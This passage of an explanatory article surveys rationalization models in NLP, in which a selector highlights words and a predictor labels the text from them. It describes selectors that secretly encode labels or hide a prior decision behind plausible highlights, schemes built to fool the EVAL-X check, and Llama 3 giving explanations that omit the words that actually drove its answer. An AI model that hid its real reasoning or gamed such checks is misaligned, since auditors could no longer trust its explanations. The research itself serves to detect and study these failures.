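| Selector picks the acting sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks the plot sentence | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome is a loss of 1. But suppose the selector starts by picking the plot sentence by chance, and the predictor adapts to it, for a loss of 2. If only the selector switches to the better sentence, the loss rises to 10, because the predictor was not trained on such sentences. If only the predictor switches, the loss rises to 20. Neither module can lower the loss by switching alone, which Yu and colleagues call interlocking.

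Retraining the predictor faster would not solve the problem. Suppose the selector picks the acting sentence in a share q of reviews, and the program always uses whichever of the two predictors has the lower average loss at that q. The predictor fitted to the plot sentence has an average loss of 2 + 8q, and the one fitted to the acting sentence has 20 − 19q. The lower of the two losses rises from 2 at q = 0 to about 7.3 at q = 2/3, then falls to 1 at q = 1. Gradient descent moves q in the direction that lowers the loss, so a selector that starts below two-thirds ends up always picking the plot sentence.

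Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in the selection probabilities. Taking the best predictor at every point means taking the lowest of many straight lines, which gives a concave curve that bulges upward in the middle. Its low points are at the corners, where the selector always makes the same choice, and some of those choices can be bad.

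A2R (attention-to-rationale) addresses interlocking by adding a second predictor during training. This predictor reads every sentence, weighted by the probability that the selector would pick it, so it always learns something from the sentences the selector currently neglects. Under certain assumptions, its loss is convex, unlike the original predictor's, so it has no false low points. The selector learns to serve both predictors while keeping their outputs close together, and the model discards the extra predictor after training. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) objects that A2R cannot guarantee that training fully escapes interlocking, and that it requires tuning how much of the second predictor's loss to mix in.

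FRESH avoids this problem because its selections are final before the predictor starts training. The disadvantage is that the selections suit the scoring classifier, and the predictor must train on them even if others would suit it better.

Dai and Goebel still describe joint training as a "chicken and egg" dilemma in 2026. They focus mainly on small models, which may learn neither good selections nor good predictions without outside help. In their method, a teacher model that can already do the task guides both steps while the small model continues to explore on its own, so the selector learns from both the teacher and the predictor's loss.

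### Correlations that selection creates

A poor selection can also become useful for predicting the label. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that joint training can create a correlation between a word and a label that the original data do not contain.

Imagine 100 film reviews, 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable, all containing the word "film". In the data, the word is worthless as a clue. Now suppose that the selector, which reads the whole review, highlights "film" in 40 of the favourable reviews and in 10 of the unfavourable ones. Among the highlights the predictor receives, "film" goes with a favourable label 40 times out of 50:

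P(favourable | "film" is in the text) = 50/100 = 0.5

P(favourable | the selector picked "film") = 40/50 = 0.8

This is sampling bias. The selector chooses each word based on something related to the label, and the predictor receives only the chosen word. The predictor can reduce the loss by learning this pattern, and the lower loss then reinforces the selector's way of choosing. In the extreme case, the highlight encodes the label completely, whatever the selected word means.

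This problem is harder to notice than interlocking. Modules stuck on the plot sentence are less accurate than they could be, which a developer may notice, but modules that have made "film" into a signal can be accurate. Cleaning the dataset beforehand would not help, since nothing is wrong with it.

Liu and colleagues propose attacking the predictor to find such correlations, then training it with an instruction that keeps it from learning them. They tested the method on six text datasets and two graph datasets, with three kinds of network, and report that it significantly outperformed recent methods of the same family. Their argument concerns joint training, but the arithmetic above applies to any selector whose choices depend on the rest of the text. This includes the selector in FRESH, which lacks only the feedback loop that would strengthen such correlations.

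### The cost in accuracy

Select-predict models usually classify less accurately than models that read the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg collected results from earlier papers, added some of their own, and calculated the percentage increase in error rate compared with an equivalent model trained on full texts.

| Dataset | Sampled masks | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (two labels) | 22.65 | 3.31 | 90.0 |
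| SST-3 (three labels) | 7.09 | 0 | 17.82 |
| SST-5 (five labels) | 9.85 | 2.97 | 13.45 |
| AG News | 33.33 | 199.02 | 50.0 |
| IMDB | 22.23 | 12.63 | 14.66 |
| Evidence Inference | 36.59 | 85.19 | 9.76 |
| MultiRC | 31.43 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| Movies | 160.0 | – | 20.0 |
| Beer reviews | 37.93 | 13.64 | – |

Of the 25 results, 23 show an increase. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the architectures differ across the table, so it can't be used to rank the methods. For example, sampling did worse than FRESH on SST-2 when Jain and colleagues ran both with BERT, although the table's SST-2 row seems to favour sampling by a wide margin. Sampling's F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.74, a 160 percent increase in error if error is measured as the shortfall from 1.

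Relative figures also depend heavily on the starting point. By the same calculation, the 90 percent for FRESH on SST-2 means that F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.81 and error rose from 0.10 to 0.19. HardKuma's 2.97 percent on SST-5 is a fall in accuracy from 47.4 to 45.84 percent. The full-text model was already wrong more than half the time on SST-5, so a loss of a point and a half is small by comparison.

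The zero for FRESH on MultiRC also needs careful interpretation. Jain and colleagues report a small drop, from 0.68 with the full text to 0.67 with FRESH, but 0.68 is a modest score for a task with two possible answers. They also asked people to do the predictor's job using the highlights. People answered 87 percent of the questions correctly with human-made highlights, 69 percent with the best highlights from FRESH, and 65 percent with random unbroken passages of the same length. FRESH's highlights evidently left out much of what a reader needs, but the full-text classifier was not making good use of that information anyway.

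Whole film reviews are easier to shorten because they are repetitive. People given a random continuous passage making up 30 percent of a review still labeled the review correctly 84 percent of the time, which helps explain why FRESH lost so little performance on them.

Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the loss to the selector being an imperfect summariser, and add that some tasks may not suit summaries. For example, deciding whether one sentence follows from another may depend on all the words in both. They also note that people, unlike the models, can highlight their reasons without making worse judgments.

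A more recent comparison suggests that the drawback persists. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß tested several designs on film reviews and on INAS, a set of 954 titles and abstracts from invasion biology that experts had sorted by the hypothesis each paper addresses. The table gives F1 scores for classification. The "two-player" model follows the design of Lei and colleagues, and the "three-player" model adds a rival predictor that is trained to predict the label from the unselected words.

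| Model | Film reviews | INAS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, full text | 0.965 | 0.776 |
| Two-player | 0.930 | 0.753 |
| Three-player | 0.955 | 0.703 |
| A2R | 0.955 | 0.654 |
| Self-training model | 0.975 | 0.777 |

All three select-predict models lost accuracy on both datasets. The two-player model lost 3.5 points on film reviews, which doubled its distance from a perfect score. A2R recovered most of that loss on film reviews but did much worse than the two-player model on INAS, so protecting against interlocking did not reliably improve classification.

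The self-training model lost nothing. Brinner and Zarrieß put its small lead over the standard classifier down to variation between training runs. It is a single network M that reads the full text and produces two things at once: a probability for each label, and a mask for each label with values between 0 and 1. They train its classification like that of any other classifier. To train the mask for a correct label c, the program makes two altered copies of the text:

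x^c = m^c · x + (1 − m^c) · b

x̄^c = (1 − m^c) · x + m^c · b

Here m^c is the mask and b is a blank filler, so the first copy fades out everything except the highlight and the second fades out the highlight. The program runs both copies through the same network. The loss is low if the network still predicts the correct labels from the first copy and gives c a low probability in the second. Fading words gradually keeps the calculation differentiable, and penalties encourage short, smooth highlights.

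Training uses the altered copies only to improve the masks, never to improve the classifier's accuracy on those copies. The classifier therefore cannot adapt to the masks, which rules out interlocking. Training takes longer than usual because it requires an extra pass and because the masks converge more slowly than the labels.

The highlights also did well on the test scores. Their comprehensiveness on film reviews was 0.851, compared with 0.210 for the two-player model. Some of that gap was to be expected, because the loss on the second copy rewards almost exactly what comprehensiveness measures.

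The self-training model avoids the loss of accuracy by dropping the restriction that caused it. However, it is no longer a select-predict model, because it decides from the full text and the unselected words can influence it directly. Liu and colleagues keep the restriction and report results comparable to or better than those of Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model. That is a respectable result, but testing whether the restriction lowers accuracy would require a comparison with the same network trained on full texts.

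## Information carried by which words are selected

A highlight can reveal the label even if none of its words support that label. Suppose a selector classifies a film review, then highlights the first word if the verdict is favourable and the last word if it is unfavourable. For "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", it highlights "The". The predictor outputs "favourable" because the visible word is at the start of the text.

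This is encoding, in which the choice of words carries information about the label beyond what the words themselves mean. The predictor in this example still receives only the highlighted words, so the guarantee provided by masking holds. But a reader who took the word "The" as the reason for the decision would be wrong.

### Counting the masks

A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. Specifying a label therefore takes at most 1 bit if it has two possible values and at most about 4.3 bits if it has 20.

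A selector that highlights 4 words of a 20-word text can choose among

(20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 4,845

masks, so its choice can carry about 12 bits. If the 4 words have to form one unbroken span, the span can start in 17 places, which still allows about 4 bits. The table adds the case of a 256-token review with 26 tokens selected, the size that Dai and Goebel use.

| Highlight | Possible masks | Capacity in bits |
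|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 words, anywhere | 4,845 | 12.2 |
| 4 of 20 words, consecutive | 17 | 4.1 |
| 26 of 256 tokens, anywhere | about 10³⁵ | 118 |
| 26 of 256 tokens, consecutive | 231 | 7.9 |

Even the tightest of these limits leaves four times the capacity a binary label needs. Penalties that favour short, connected highlights make the explanation easier to read, but they do not prevent the selector from encoding the label in its choice of words.

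These counts are upper limits, because encoding also requires a predictor that can distinguish which mask the selector chose. In h⊙x, zeros replace the hidden words, so the predictor receives each visible word and its position. FRESH removes the hidden words, so the original positions of the visible words are lost. Its selector could still encode the label through the choice of words, for instance by selecting a comma from every favourable review and a full stop from every unfavourable one.

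### Trojan explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg use the name "Trojan explanation" for any explanation that carries information in a way its reader does not expect. They describe three types:

1. Highlight signal. The mask alone contains the label, as when the selector highlights the start of the text for one label and the end for the other. It could also highlight more than half of the text for one label and less than half for the other.
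2. Arbitrary token mapping. The highlighted tokens stand for labels in a way that means nothing to the reader. Commas might stand for one label and full stops for another, or the number of capital letters might determine the label.
3. The default class. The selector passes on telling words for every label except one. A news classifier with four topics could highlight typical words for three of them and uninformative words for the fourth, and the predictor would learn to output the fourth topic whenever the highlight points to none of the others.

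A Trojan explanation, in which the choice of highlighted words encodes the answer, can mislead a reader even when the decision is sound. A doctor checking a trial report would distrust an answer whose highlight consisted of commas, although the selector might have read the report correctly and used the commas to pass the right answer to the predictor.

To test whether real models leave such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained select-predict models with three methods. They trained a separate recurrent network to predict each model's decision from the mask alone, without the words. The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly. Dashes mark cases where training did not converge.

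| Dataset | Chance | Sampled masks | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AG News | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20News (20 discussion topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |

Nearly all the figures are clearly above chance. The highest accuracy on a two-label task is 69.1 percent, for sampled masks on IMDB. If the two decisions are equally common and the errors symmetrical, guesses with that accuracy carry about 0.11 bits, roughly a ninth of the one bit needed to specify the decision. The network recovered only a small part of this information from the mask, though a better network might recover more.

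Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the result does not prove that the predictor uses the signal. They conclude only that the predictor is not guaranteed to ignore it. A selector that chooses words only for their meaning could produce the same figures. For example, if satisfied reviewers tend to give their verdict early and dissatisfied ones late, a selector that picks out the verdict will produce different masks for the two labels. The guessing network could also learn the length of the text from the mask, which has one entry per word, and length may differ between labels for reasons unrelated to the selector.

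Their other experiment has a more informative baseline. A small network predicted the decision from the length of the highlighted text and the number of capital letters, commas, full stops, dashes, brackets and similar characters in it. For comparison, another network used the same counts taken over the full text.

| Dataset | Full text | Sampled masks | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 41.4 | 46.8 | 47.7 | 43.3 |
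| IMDB | 51.2 | 57.8 | – | 52.5 |
| 20News | 8.9 | – | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| Elec | 56.4 | 60.4 | – | 57.7 |

In every case, the counts predicted the decision better after selection than before it. Selection had therefore strengthened the link between the decision and features that few readers would consider relevant. The increase was between 4 and 7 points for sampled masks and between 1 and 4 points for FRESH, though an increase of 1 point could easily be noise. The larger increases under joint training are consistent with the two modules having adapted to each other, but the 20News row shows the opposite pattern.

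These figures also do not show that any predictor counts commas, because phrases that express a verdict may contain more of them. A direct test would be to keep the mask in place, replace the visible words with neutral ones, and check whether the predictor still gives the original label.

### Checking the words left out

Researchers knew before these experiments that encoding was possible. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* credits *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), by Yu, Chang and colleagues, with the warning that a selector trained jointly with a predictor may make the prediction itself and encode it in the words it selects. The resulting highlight is degenerate, meaning that it predicts the label well but contains no evidence for it.

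Yu, Chang and colleagues identify two weaknesses in how the selector and predictor cooperate, and propose a remedy for each. One weakness is that the selector usually has no direct access to the label it is supposed to justify, so it selects poorly. Their "introspective" selector first predicts the label, then uses that prediction to choose words.

The other weakness is that nothing controls the information left outside the highlight. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* therefore adds an adversary, the rival predictor of the three-player model, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector learns to make the adversary fail. If the selector highlights a comma to signal a favourable verdict, "superb" remains among the unselected words, the adversary uses it to predict the label, and the selector incurs a penalty until it moves "superb" into the highlight. The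 paper reports that the two remedies together keep accuracy high and produce comprehensive highlights.

The adversary is important because the introspective selector has a predicted label before it selects any words, so it could encode that label in its selection. Complement control only forces informative words into the highlight. It does not stop the selector from adding information through its choice among those words, and the adversary sometimes cannot detect this.

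### Why joint training permits encoding

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, demonstrated encoding with handwritten digits. They used L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together, and let the selector choose only one pixel from each 28 × 28 image. The predictor then identified the digit correctly 96.0 percent of the time. One pixel's brightness is not enough to distinguish ten digits, so the selector must convey the digit through which of the 784 positions it chooses.

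Jethani and colleagues prove that this behaviour is optimal under the training objective if the input determines the label without noise, there are no more labels than input features, and each additional selected feature raises the penalty. The best solution then selects at most one feature. The selector classifies the input and encodes the label in the mask with the lowest possible penalty.

The cost function for sampled masks contains a penalty of this kind, λ₁ for each selected word. If a review needs five words to make its verdict clear, highlighting them incurs a penalty of 5λ₁, while a single code word would let the predictor do equally well for a penalty of λ₁. The penalty is meant to keep explanations readable, but it also favors selectors that encode the verdict in their choice of words. The modest results from the mask experiments suggest that gradient descent often finds at most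 part of such a code.

Even when the labels are noisy, the selector can encode the prediction in its choice of mask. If enough masks are available, one can stand for "90 percent favourable" and another for "60 percent favourable", and the predictor can output the right probability without using the content of the selected words.

A selector can also encode information through its choice of relevant words. Jethani and colleagues call an input a control flow feature if it determines which other inputs matter. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal value means that heart imaging will best predict survival, while a normal value may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use the troponin value to choose an image and pass on the image without the value. The predictor can then infer from the image type whether the value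 was abnormal. In the review "dull plot, superb acting", the hidden word "acting" played the same role as the troponin value.

Jethani and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which one control feature mattered for every example. Three jointly trained methods selected it in only 24 to 62 percent of cases. *Hide&Seek* (2026) extends the argument to a more relaxed setting in which the output depends only on the range a feature falls in, such as whether it is negative. L2X and a similar method, INVASE, can still leak information there, since a selector needs only 1 bit to convey whether a number is negative. The analysis concerns numerical features and does not test the methods on text.

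### Predictors trained on random subsets

A predictor can learn a code only if its training highlights come from the selector that uses the code. Jethani and colleagues therefore train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on random subsets of the input. A coin flip for each feature decides whether it stays visible, so the mask is independent of both the input and the label. The evaluator learns by maximising

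E[ log P(y | r ⊙ x) ]

where r is the random mask. It can only learn what the visible values say about the label.

In the example of the imaginary reviews that all contain "film", the jointly trained predictor learned to assign "favourable" a probability of 0.8. In an evaluator's training on random subsets, "film" would appear equally often with both labels, so the evaluator would assign a probability of 0.5. A gap between the predictor's and the evaluator's accuracy on the same highlights is therefore a sign of encoding.

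Training a new predictor on the selector's highlights, as FRESH does in its last stage, would not reveal the problem, because the new predictor could learn the same code.

REAL-X turns the evaluator into a training method. The predictor learns from random subsets, as above, while the selector learns to choose words that this predictor can use:

maximise over θ_s:  E[ log P(y | h ⊙ x) − λ Σ h_t ]

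Encoding information in the pattern of selections does not help the selector, because the predictor is never trained on those selections. The table shows the percentage of digits identified correctly from each method's highlights. BASE-X is a jointly trained version of REAL-X, included as a control.

| Method | Its own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
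| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to the 10 percent expected from guessing, which is strong evidence that the positions of its selected pixels encoded the digit. BASE-X signalled some digits by selecting very few pixels or none, much like the default class among the Trojans. On the synthetic data, REAL-X selected the control feature every time, although more of its selected features were irrelevant.

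Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank highlights on 50 chest X-rays by whether each highlight contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for the next best method. The ranking shows that the highlights contained medically useful regions, but radiologists cannot tell from a highlight whether or how the predictor used it.

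None of these experiments used text, and long texts are hard for the evaluator. If a coin flip decides whether each token in a 256-token review stays visible, about 128 tokens remain, with a standard deviation of 8. To evaluate a 26-token highlight, the evaluator would have to work with far fewer tokens than it ever saw in training. A perfectly trained evaluator would in theory handle every subset correctly, but Jethani and colleagues concede that such training may be hard to achieve.

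### A definition based on conditional dependence

The definition of a Trojan depends on what a reader expects, which makes it difficult to test for. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, offer a definition that depends only on probabilities. Let v be a set of positions in the text, x_v the words at those positions, and E_v a variable that equals 1 if the selector chose exactly those positions. A highlight with words a encodes if

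P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

A selection method counts as encoding if knowing that the selector chose the highlighted words changes the probability of the label, compared with knowing only that those words occur in their positions. This difference must hold for a set of highlights that has a probability above zero. In statistical terms, the label and the selector's choice are dependent even after conditioning on the selected words.

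If "film" always occurs in the same position, the imaginary film reviews meet this definition, with 0.8 on the left and 0.5 on the right. The control word "acting" also meets it. Suppose "dull plot, superb acting" and "dull plot, superb lighting" are the only two texts and are equally common. The model labels the first favourable and the second unfavourable, so each label still has probability 0.5 given that the third word is "superb". Knowing that the selector chose "superb" determines the label. In the causal graph of the pipeline, this extra information comes through the arrow from the text to the mask.

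Encoding requires two conditions. The selected words must leave some doubt about whether the selector would choose them, and the selector's choice must provide information about the label beyond what the words themselves provide. A selector that always picks the first four words fails the first condition, because its choice is never in doubt. A selector that picks words at random fails the second. Neither encodes, but neither is likely to produce useful highlights, so the absence of encoding is not enough to make an explanation good.

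The absence of encoding guarantees a property that Puli and colleagues call "what you see is what you get". If a highlight does not encode, the two probabilities are equal. A reader can then judge the evidence from the visible words without wondering how the selector chose them, because the highlight contains all the informative inputs that shaped the selection.

This definition only partly overlaps with the Trojan definition. If commas were more common in favourable reviews, a highlighted comma could be genuine evidence under the 2024 definition and still baffle readers. "Superb" looks like a natural explanation for a favourable label, but it encodes in the example with "acting".

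The definition also gives a way to check complement control. Puli and colleagues construct three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, each determined by a fair coin. If *c* is 1, the label has a 90 percent chance of matching *a*, and if *c* is 0, it has a 90 percent chance of matching *b*. A selector shows *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0, always hiding *c*. The selector encodes, because *a* alone predicts the label with probability 0.7, while *a* and the fact that the selector chose it predict the label with probability 0.9.

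The two unselected inputs carry no information about the label. When the selector shows a, for example, b is irrelevant and c alone is unrelated to the label. Puli and colleagues prove that two existing scores based on the unselected inputs, including ROAR, therefore give this highlight a perfect rating. An adversary that predicts the label from the unselected inputs would also do no better than chance, so it would not push the selector to show c.

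The same paper shows that attention weights can produce encoding highlights. In its example, a small attention model approaches the best possible predictions, and selecting the input with the most attention produces a highlight that encodes. FRESH can take its highlights from attention weights, so training the predictor separately does not rule out encoding.

### Encoding that passes EVAL-X

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* tested whether EVAL-X catches deliberate encoding on film reviews. Hsia and colleagues count encoding as detected when the evaluator's accuracy is more than 10 points below the classifier's. Their first scheme takes the label predicted by an ordinary classifier and highlights the words in the review that occur most disproportionately often in training reviews with that label. The classifier's accuracy was 92.5 percent, and the appendix gives the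 evaluator's accuracy for highlights of different lengths.

| Highlighted tokens | EVAL-X accuracy (%) | Detected as encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 | Yes |
| 5 | 77.6 | Yes |
| 10 | 83.7 | No |
| 20 | 89.4 | No |
| 100 | 92.4 | No |

In the other scheme, anyone with a copy of the evaluator, EVAL-X, can search the review for one token that makes EVAL-X output the predicted label, then highlight that token. The evaluator's accuracy then equals the classifier's. For the case where no copy is available, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator and used their votes to select tokens. This method passed the accuracy test with 50 or more tokens. They conclude that the EVAL-X metrics are unsuitable as benchmarks.

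How damaging the first scheme is depends on how encoding is defined. Hsia and colleagues apply the term to any highlight generated from the predicted label alone, so all five rows of the table count as encoding. The 2024 definition depends on how much information the choice of words adds to the words themselves. With 100 tokens highlighted, the evaluator predicts the label almost as well as the classifier does, so those words are good evidence for the label regardless of how the scheme chose them. With 10 tokens, a gap of almost 9 points remains, but it falls within the cutoff.

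Puli and colleagues also distinguish two standards for a test of encoding. A weak detector gives its best possible score only to highlights that do not encode. A strong detector ranks every highlight that does not encode above every one that does. They prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector if it scores the log probability of the label, but it is not a strong one. In the example with a, b and c, the encoding highlight scores −0.44, which is higher than the −0.69 for always showing c, which does not encode.

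This proof does not cover the two metrics that Hsia and colleagues beat, accuracy and a measure of how well the evaluator ranks examples. Accuracy is the same whether the correct label gets a probability of 0.55 or 0.95, so it can miss the information that a highlight leaves out. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several encoding highlights matched the best possible score on both metrics.

The proof also assumes that the evaluator's probabilities are correct. Puli and colleagues give an example in which a badly trained evaluator gives a perfect score to highlights that contain only noise. Searching for a token that triggers the desired output exploits the same weakness, so scoring with log-probabilities instead of accuracy would not by itself protect against someone who has a copy of an imperfect evaluator.

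### Measuring the extra information

Puli and colleagues propose a score, STRIPE-X, that subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · (information about y in the selector's choice, given the selected words)

The information term is the average conditional mutual information between y and E_v, and it is zero exactly when the highlights do not encode. With a large enough penalty weight α, the score is a strong detector. For two equally common labels, any score below ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 indicates encoding.

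For reviews in which the selector highlights "film", the information term is 0.19, in the same natural-logarithm units as the score. The evaluator outputs 0.5, so the EVAL-X part is −0.69. With α = 20, as in the experiments, the total is about −4.5, far below the threshold.

In one experiment, each image had four patches, with colours on the left and pictures of a cat or dog on the right. Blue meant the upper picture determined the label, and red meant the lower one did.

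| Highlight | Encodes | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the relevant picture | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower picture | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The relevant picture without the colour | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best fits the predicted label | Yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The upper or lower colour patch, depending on the label | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X ranks two of the encoding highlights above the fixed picture. STRIPE-X puts all three below it.

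REAL-X, which was designed to prevent encoding, also failed this test when limited to one patch. In every example in the dataset, it selected the relevant picture but not the colour. An explanation without encoding needs both patches, but when only one is allowed, a predictor trained on random subsets does better with the picture. Strict length limits can therefore produce encoding even when the selector and predictor share no code.

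Puli and colleagues then examined explanations written by the language model Llama 3. They generated 10,000 short reviews from templates, each with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film. A closing sentence either left the adjectives as they were or told the reader to reverse them. They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and a few words that explained it, and instructed it to include every word it had looked at.

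Llama 3 scored −2.78 on its five most common selections, well below the threshold. In more than 70 percent of the data, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective that was. For example, it selected only "hollow" from a review in which the day was "resplendent" and the film was "hollow", and only "resplendent" when the closing sentence reversed the adjectives.

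The score depends heavily on α. The EVAL-X part was −0.497 and the information term 0.114, so any weight below about 1.7 would have left the total above the threshold. A large weight also magnifies errors in estimating the information term, and Puli and colleagues warn that such errors can make a non-encoding highlight look like an encoding one. The missing closing sentences are more direct evidence, since anyone can check a selection against the template. Ordinary reviews have no template that identifies the controlling words, so judgments about them would depend on the estimate.

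## When the selector decides first

A highlight can mislead even when its words carry their ordinary meaning. If a model labels a film review unfavourable and highlights "disappointed", the word looks like a good reason for the label. But the selector may have determined the label from some other word, then passed "disappointed" to the predictor because it would lead to the same label. Jacovi and Goldberg call such a selector dominant.

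Their example is an invented review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model wrongly labels it unfavourable and highlights "disappointed". The real cause is "Iran". In this imaginary case, "Iran" predicts an unfavourable label better than "disappointed" does, because people also write "not disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the label favourable.

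Jacovi and Goldberg suppose that the selector learned to imitate human highlights. People avoid giving a country's name as their reason for condemning a film, so highlighting "Iran" would raise the selector's loss, but using "Iran" to choose a different word to highlight would not. A developer who trusts the highlight will conclude that the model misreads "disappointed", and may add training reviews that say "not disappointed". The model could still be biased against films about Iran after that change. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as an incentive for the model to lie, but the loss could produce the behaviour without any intent.

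### How "disappointed" becomes a reliable cue

"Disappointed" can become a cue, just as "film" did in the imaginary reviews that all contained it. Suppose 1,000 training reviews contain "disappointed", but the selector passes the word to the predictor only when the review also mentions Iran.

| Reviews containing "disappointed" | Number | Unfavourable | Share unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 |
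| Mention Iran; selector passes on "disappointed" | 200 | 180 | 0.90 |
| Do not mention Iran; selector passes on another word | 800 | 320 | 0.40 |

In the data as a whole, "disappointed" predicts the label no better than chance. Among the highlights, it appears with an unfavourable label nine times out of ten. The predictor never receives "Iran", yet "disappointed" now predicts the label as well as "Iran" does in these reviews. Liu and colleagues write the label's probability in the whole data as P(Y | Z) and its probability among the highlights as P(Y | Z, g), where Z is the highlighted text and g is the selector. Earlier methods treated highlights as if they gave P(Y | Z), but training on a selector's choices gives P(Y | Z, g).

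Liu and colleagues look for such cues by training an attacker, an extra selector that picks words from each review to make the predictor output the wrong label. From a favourable review that says "not disappointed", the attacker could pick "disappointed" and obtain an unfavourable label. On beer reviews, the attacker succeeded very often against an ordinary jointly trained predictor. Liu and colleagues then trained the predictor to assign equal probability to both labels when given the attacker's words, and the attacker's success rate fell to around 50 percent, close to chance.

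That training would make "disappointed" less useful to a dominant selector, but the selector could still decide first and then pass the predictor a word that is itself good evidence.

### Good evidence that was not the reason

Suppose 95 percent of reviews containing "dreadful" are unfavourable, whether or not they mention Iran. The selector decides a review is unfavourable because it contains "Iran", then passes "dreadful" to the predictor. The selector's choice adds nothing to what the word already indicates, so this highlight does not encode by the definition of Puli and colleagues. A reader can safely treat "dreadful" as evidence about the review. But if the same review had mentioned Hawaii instead of Iran, the selector might have passed on "interesting", and the predictor might have labelled the review favourable.

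The "disappointed" highlight does encode by that definition, because the selector's choice raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9. Dominance and encoding can therefore occur together, but a test for encoding would miss the "dreadful" case. Jacovi and Goldberg instead contrast dominant selectors with Trojan explanations, in which the highlight carries information that its reader misunderstands. A dominant selector's highlight is useless as an explanation even to someone who reads it correctly.

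Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine two models that label a long Amazon review of a book holder. The reviewer calls it "nice", strong and sturdy, but complains about the price and about clamps that tend to fall off. Both models label the review positive, but one highlights only "nice", while the other highlights a fuller selection that works as a summary. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the first model's selector clearly made a hidden decision, since "nice" trivially supports the label and leaves the predictor nothing to decide. With the fuller selection, a reader can at least see that one module summarises the review and the other labels the summary.

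The difference matters to someone disputing the decision. If the highlight is "nice", a claim that the product's sturdiness played no part seems impossible to verify, because the selector may have relied on words outside the highlight. The same claim seems safer with the summary.

The length of the highlight is weak evidence of whether the selector determined the label first. A simple selector that always picks the first word of praise or blame would also return "nice", without having classified the review. A dominant selector could pass on a long summary that looks balanced but leads the predictor to the label the selector has already computed. Editing the review would help to distinguish the two selectors. If "ugly" replaced "nice", the simple selector would pass on "ugly" and the label would probably change. A selector that had already computed a positive label could pass on "sturdy" instead.

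### The hidden first prediction

The advertised chain has two steps, selection and prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a dominant selector turns it into "predict-select-predict". With c′ for the hidden classifier, v for its verdict and s′ for the rule that picks words to match, the chain becomes

v = c′(x)

h = s′(x, v)

y = m_p(h ⊙ x)

The selector m_s can contain the first two steps, since m_s(x) = s′(x, c′(x)) is a function from a text to a mask. The published formula therefore still holds, but the highlighted text now depends on a verdict, c′(x), that the reader never sees.

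Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, show how to build such a model deliberately. They start with a black-box classifier that reads the full text. A selector then highlights the first word if the classifier's output is positive and the first two words if it is negative. They propose training a predictor to reproduce that output from the highlight. The predictor only has to count the visible words, so the whole model can be as accurate as the black box. It is also just as hard to interpret, because the black box determines every highlight.

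Selecting more words would not solve the problem. The selector could highlight all the relevant evidence along with the original one-word or two-word signal, and the predictor could use only the signal. The selector in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* that predicts openly before it selects does not prevent this either. Zheng and colleagues note that the extra words would make the problem harder to see.

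In a version that is harder to detect, the selector highlights the three most positive words after a positive verdict and the three most negative words after a negative one. It finds them by measuring how close each word's vector is to the vectors of words on a positive or negative list. For the book holder, a positive verdict might produce "nice", "strong" and "sturdy", and a negative one "expensive", "heavy" and "fall". Either highlight would look like a reasonable basis for its verdict.

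A developer could then train a single network to imitate the separate classifier and the word picker together, and the result would look like a normal selector. Zheng and colleagues argue that a flexible enough selector could also learn this behaviour without anyone designing it. Their construction proves that a select-predict model can hide a decision, but it doesn't prove that ordinary training often produces such models.

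They compare the highlight to the final internal features of an image classifier. Those features are a condensed version of the image, and similar images tend to have similar features, but researchers rarely treat them as an explanation because the network that computes them is a black box. A person can read "superb" and judge whether it supports a favourable label, but can't do that with a list of unlabelled numbers, so the comparison understates one advantage of text. It does hold for the question of why the network chose "superb" over another word.

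### Swapping words for synonyms

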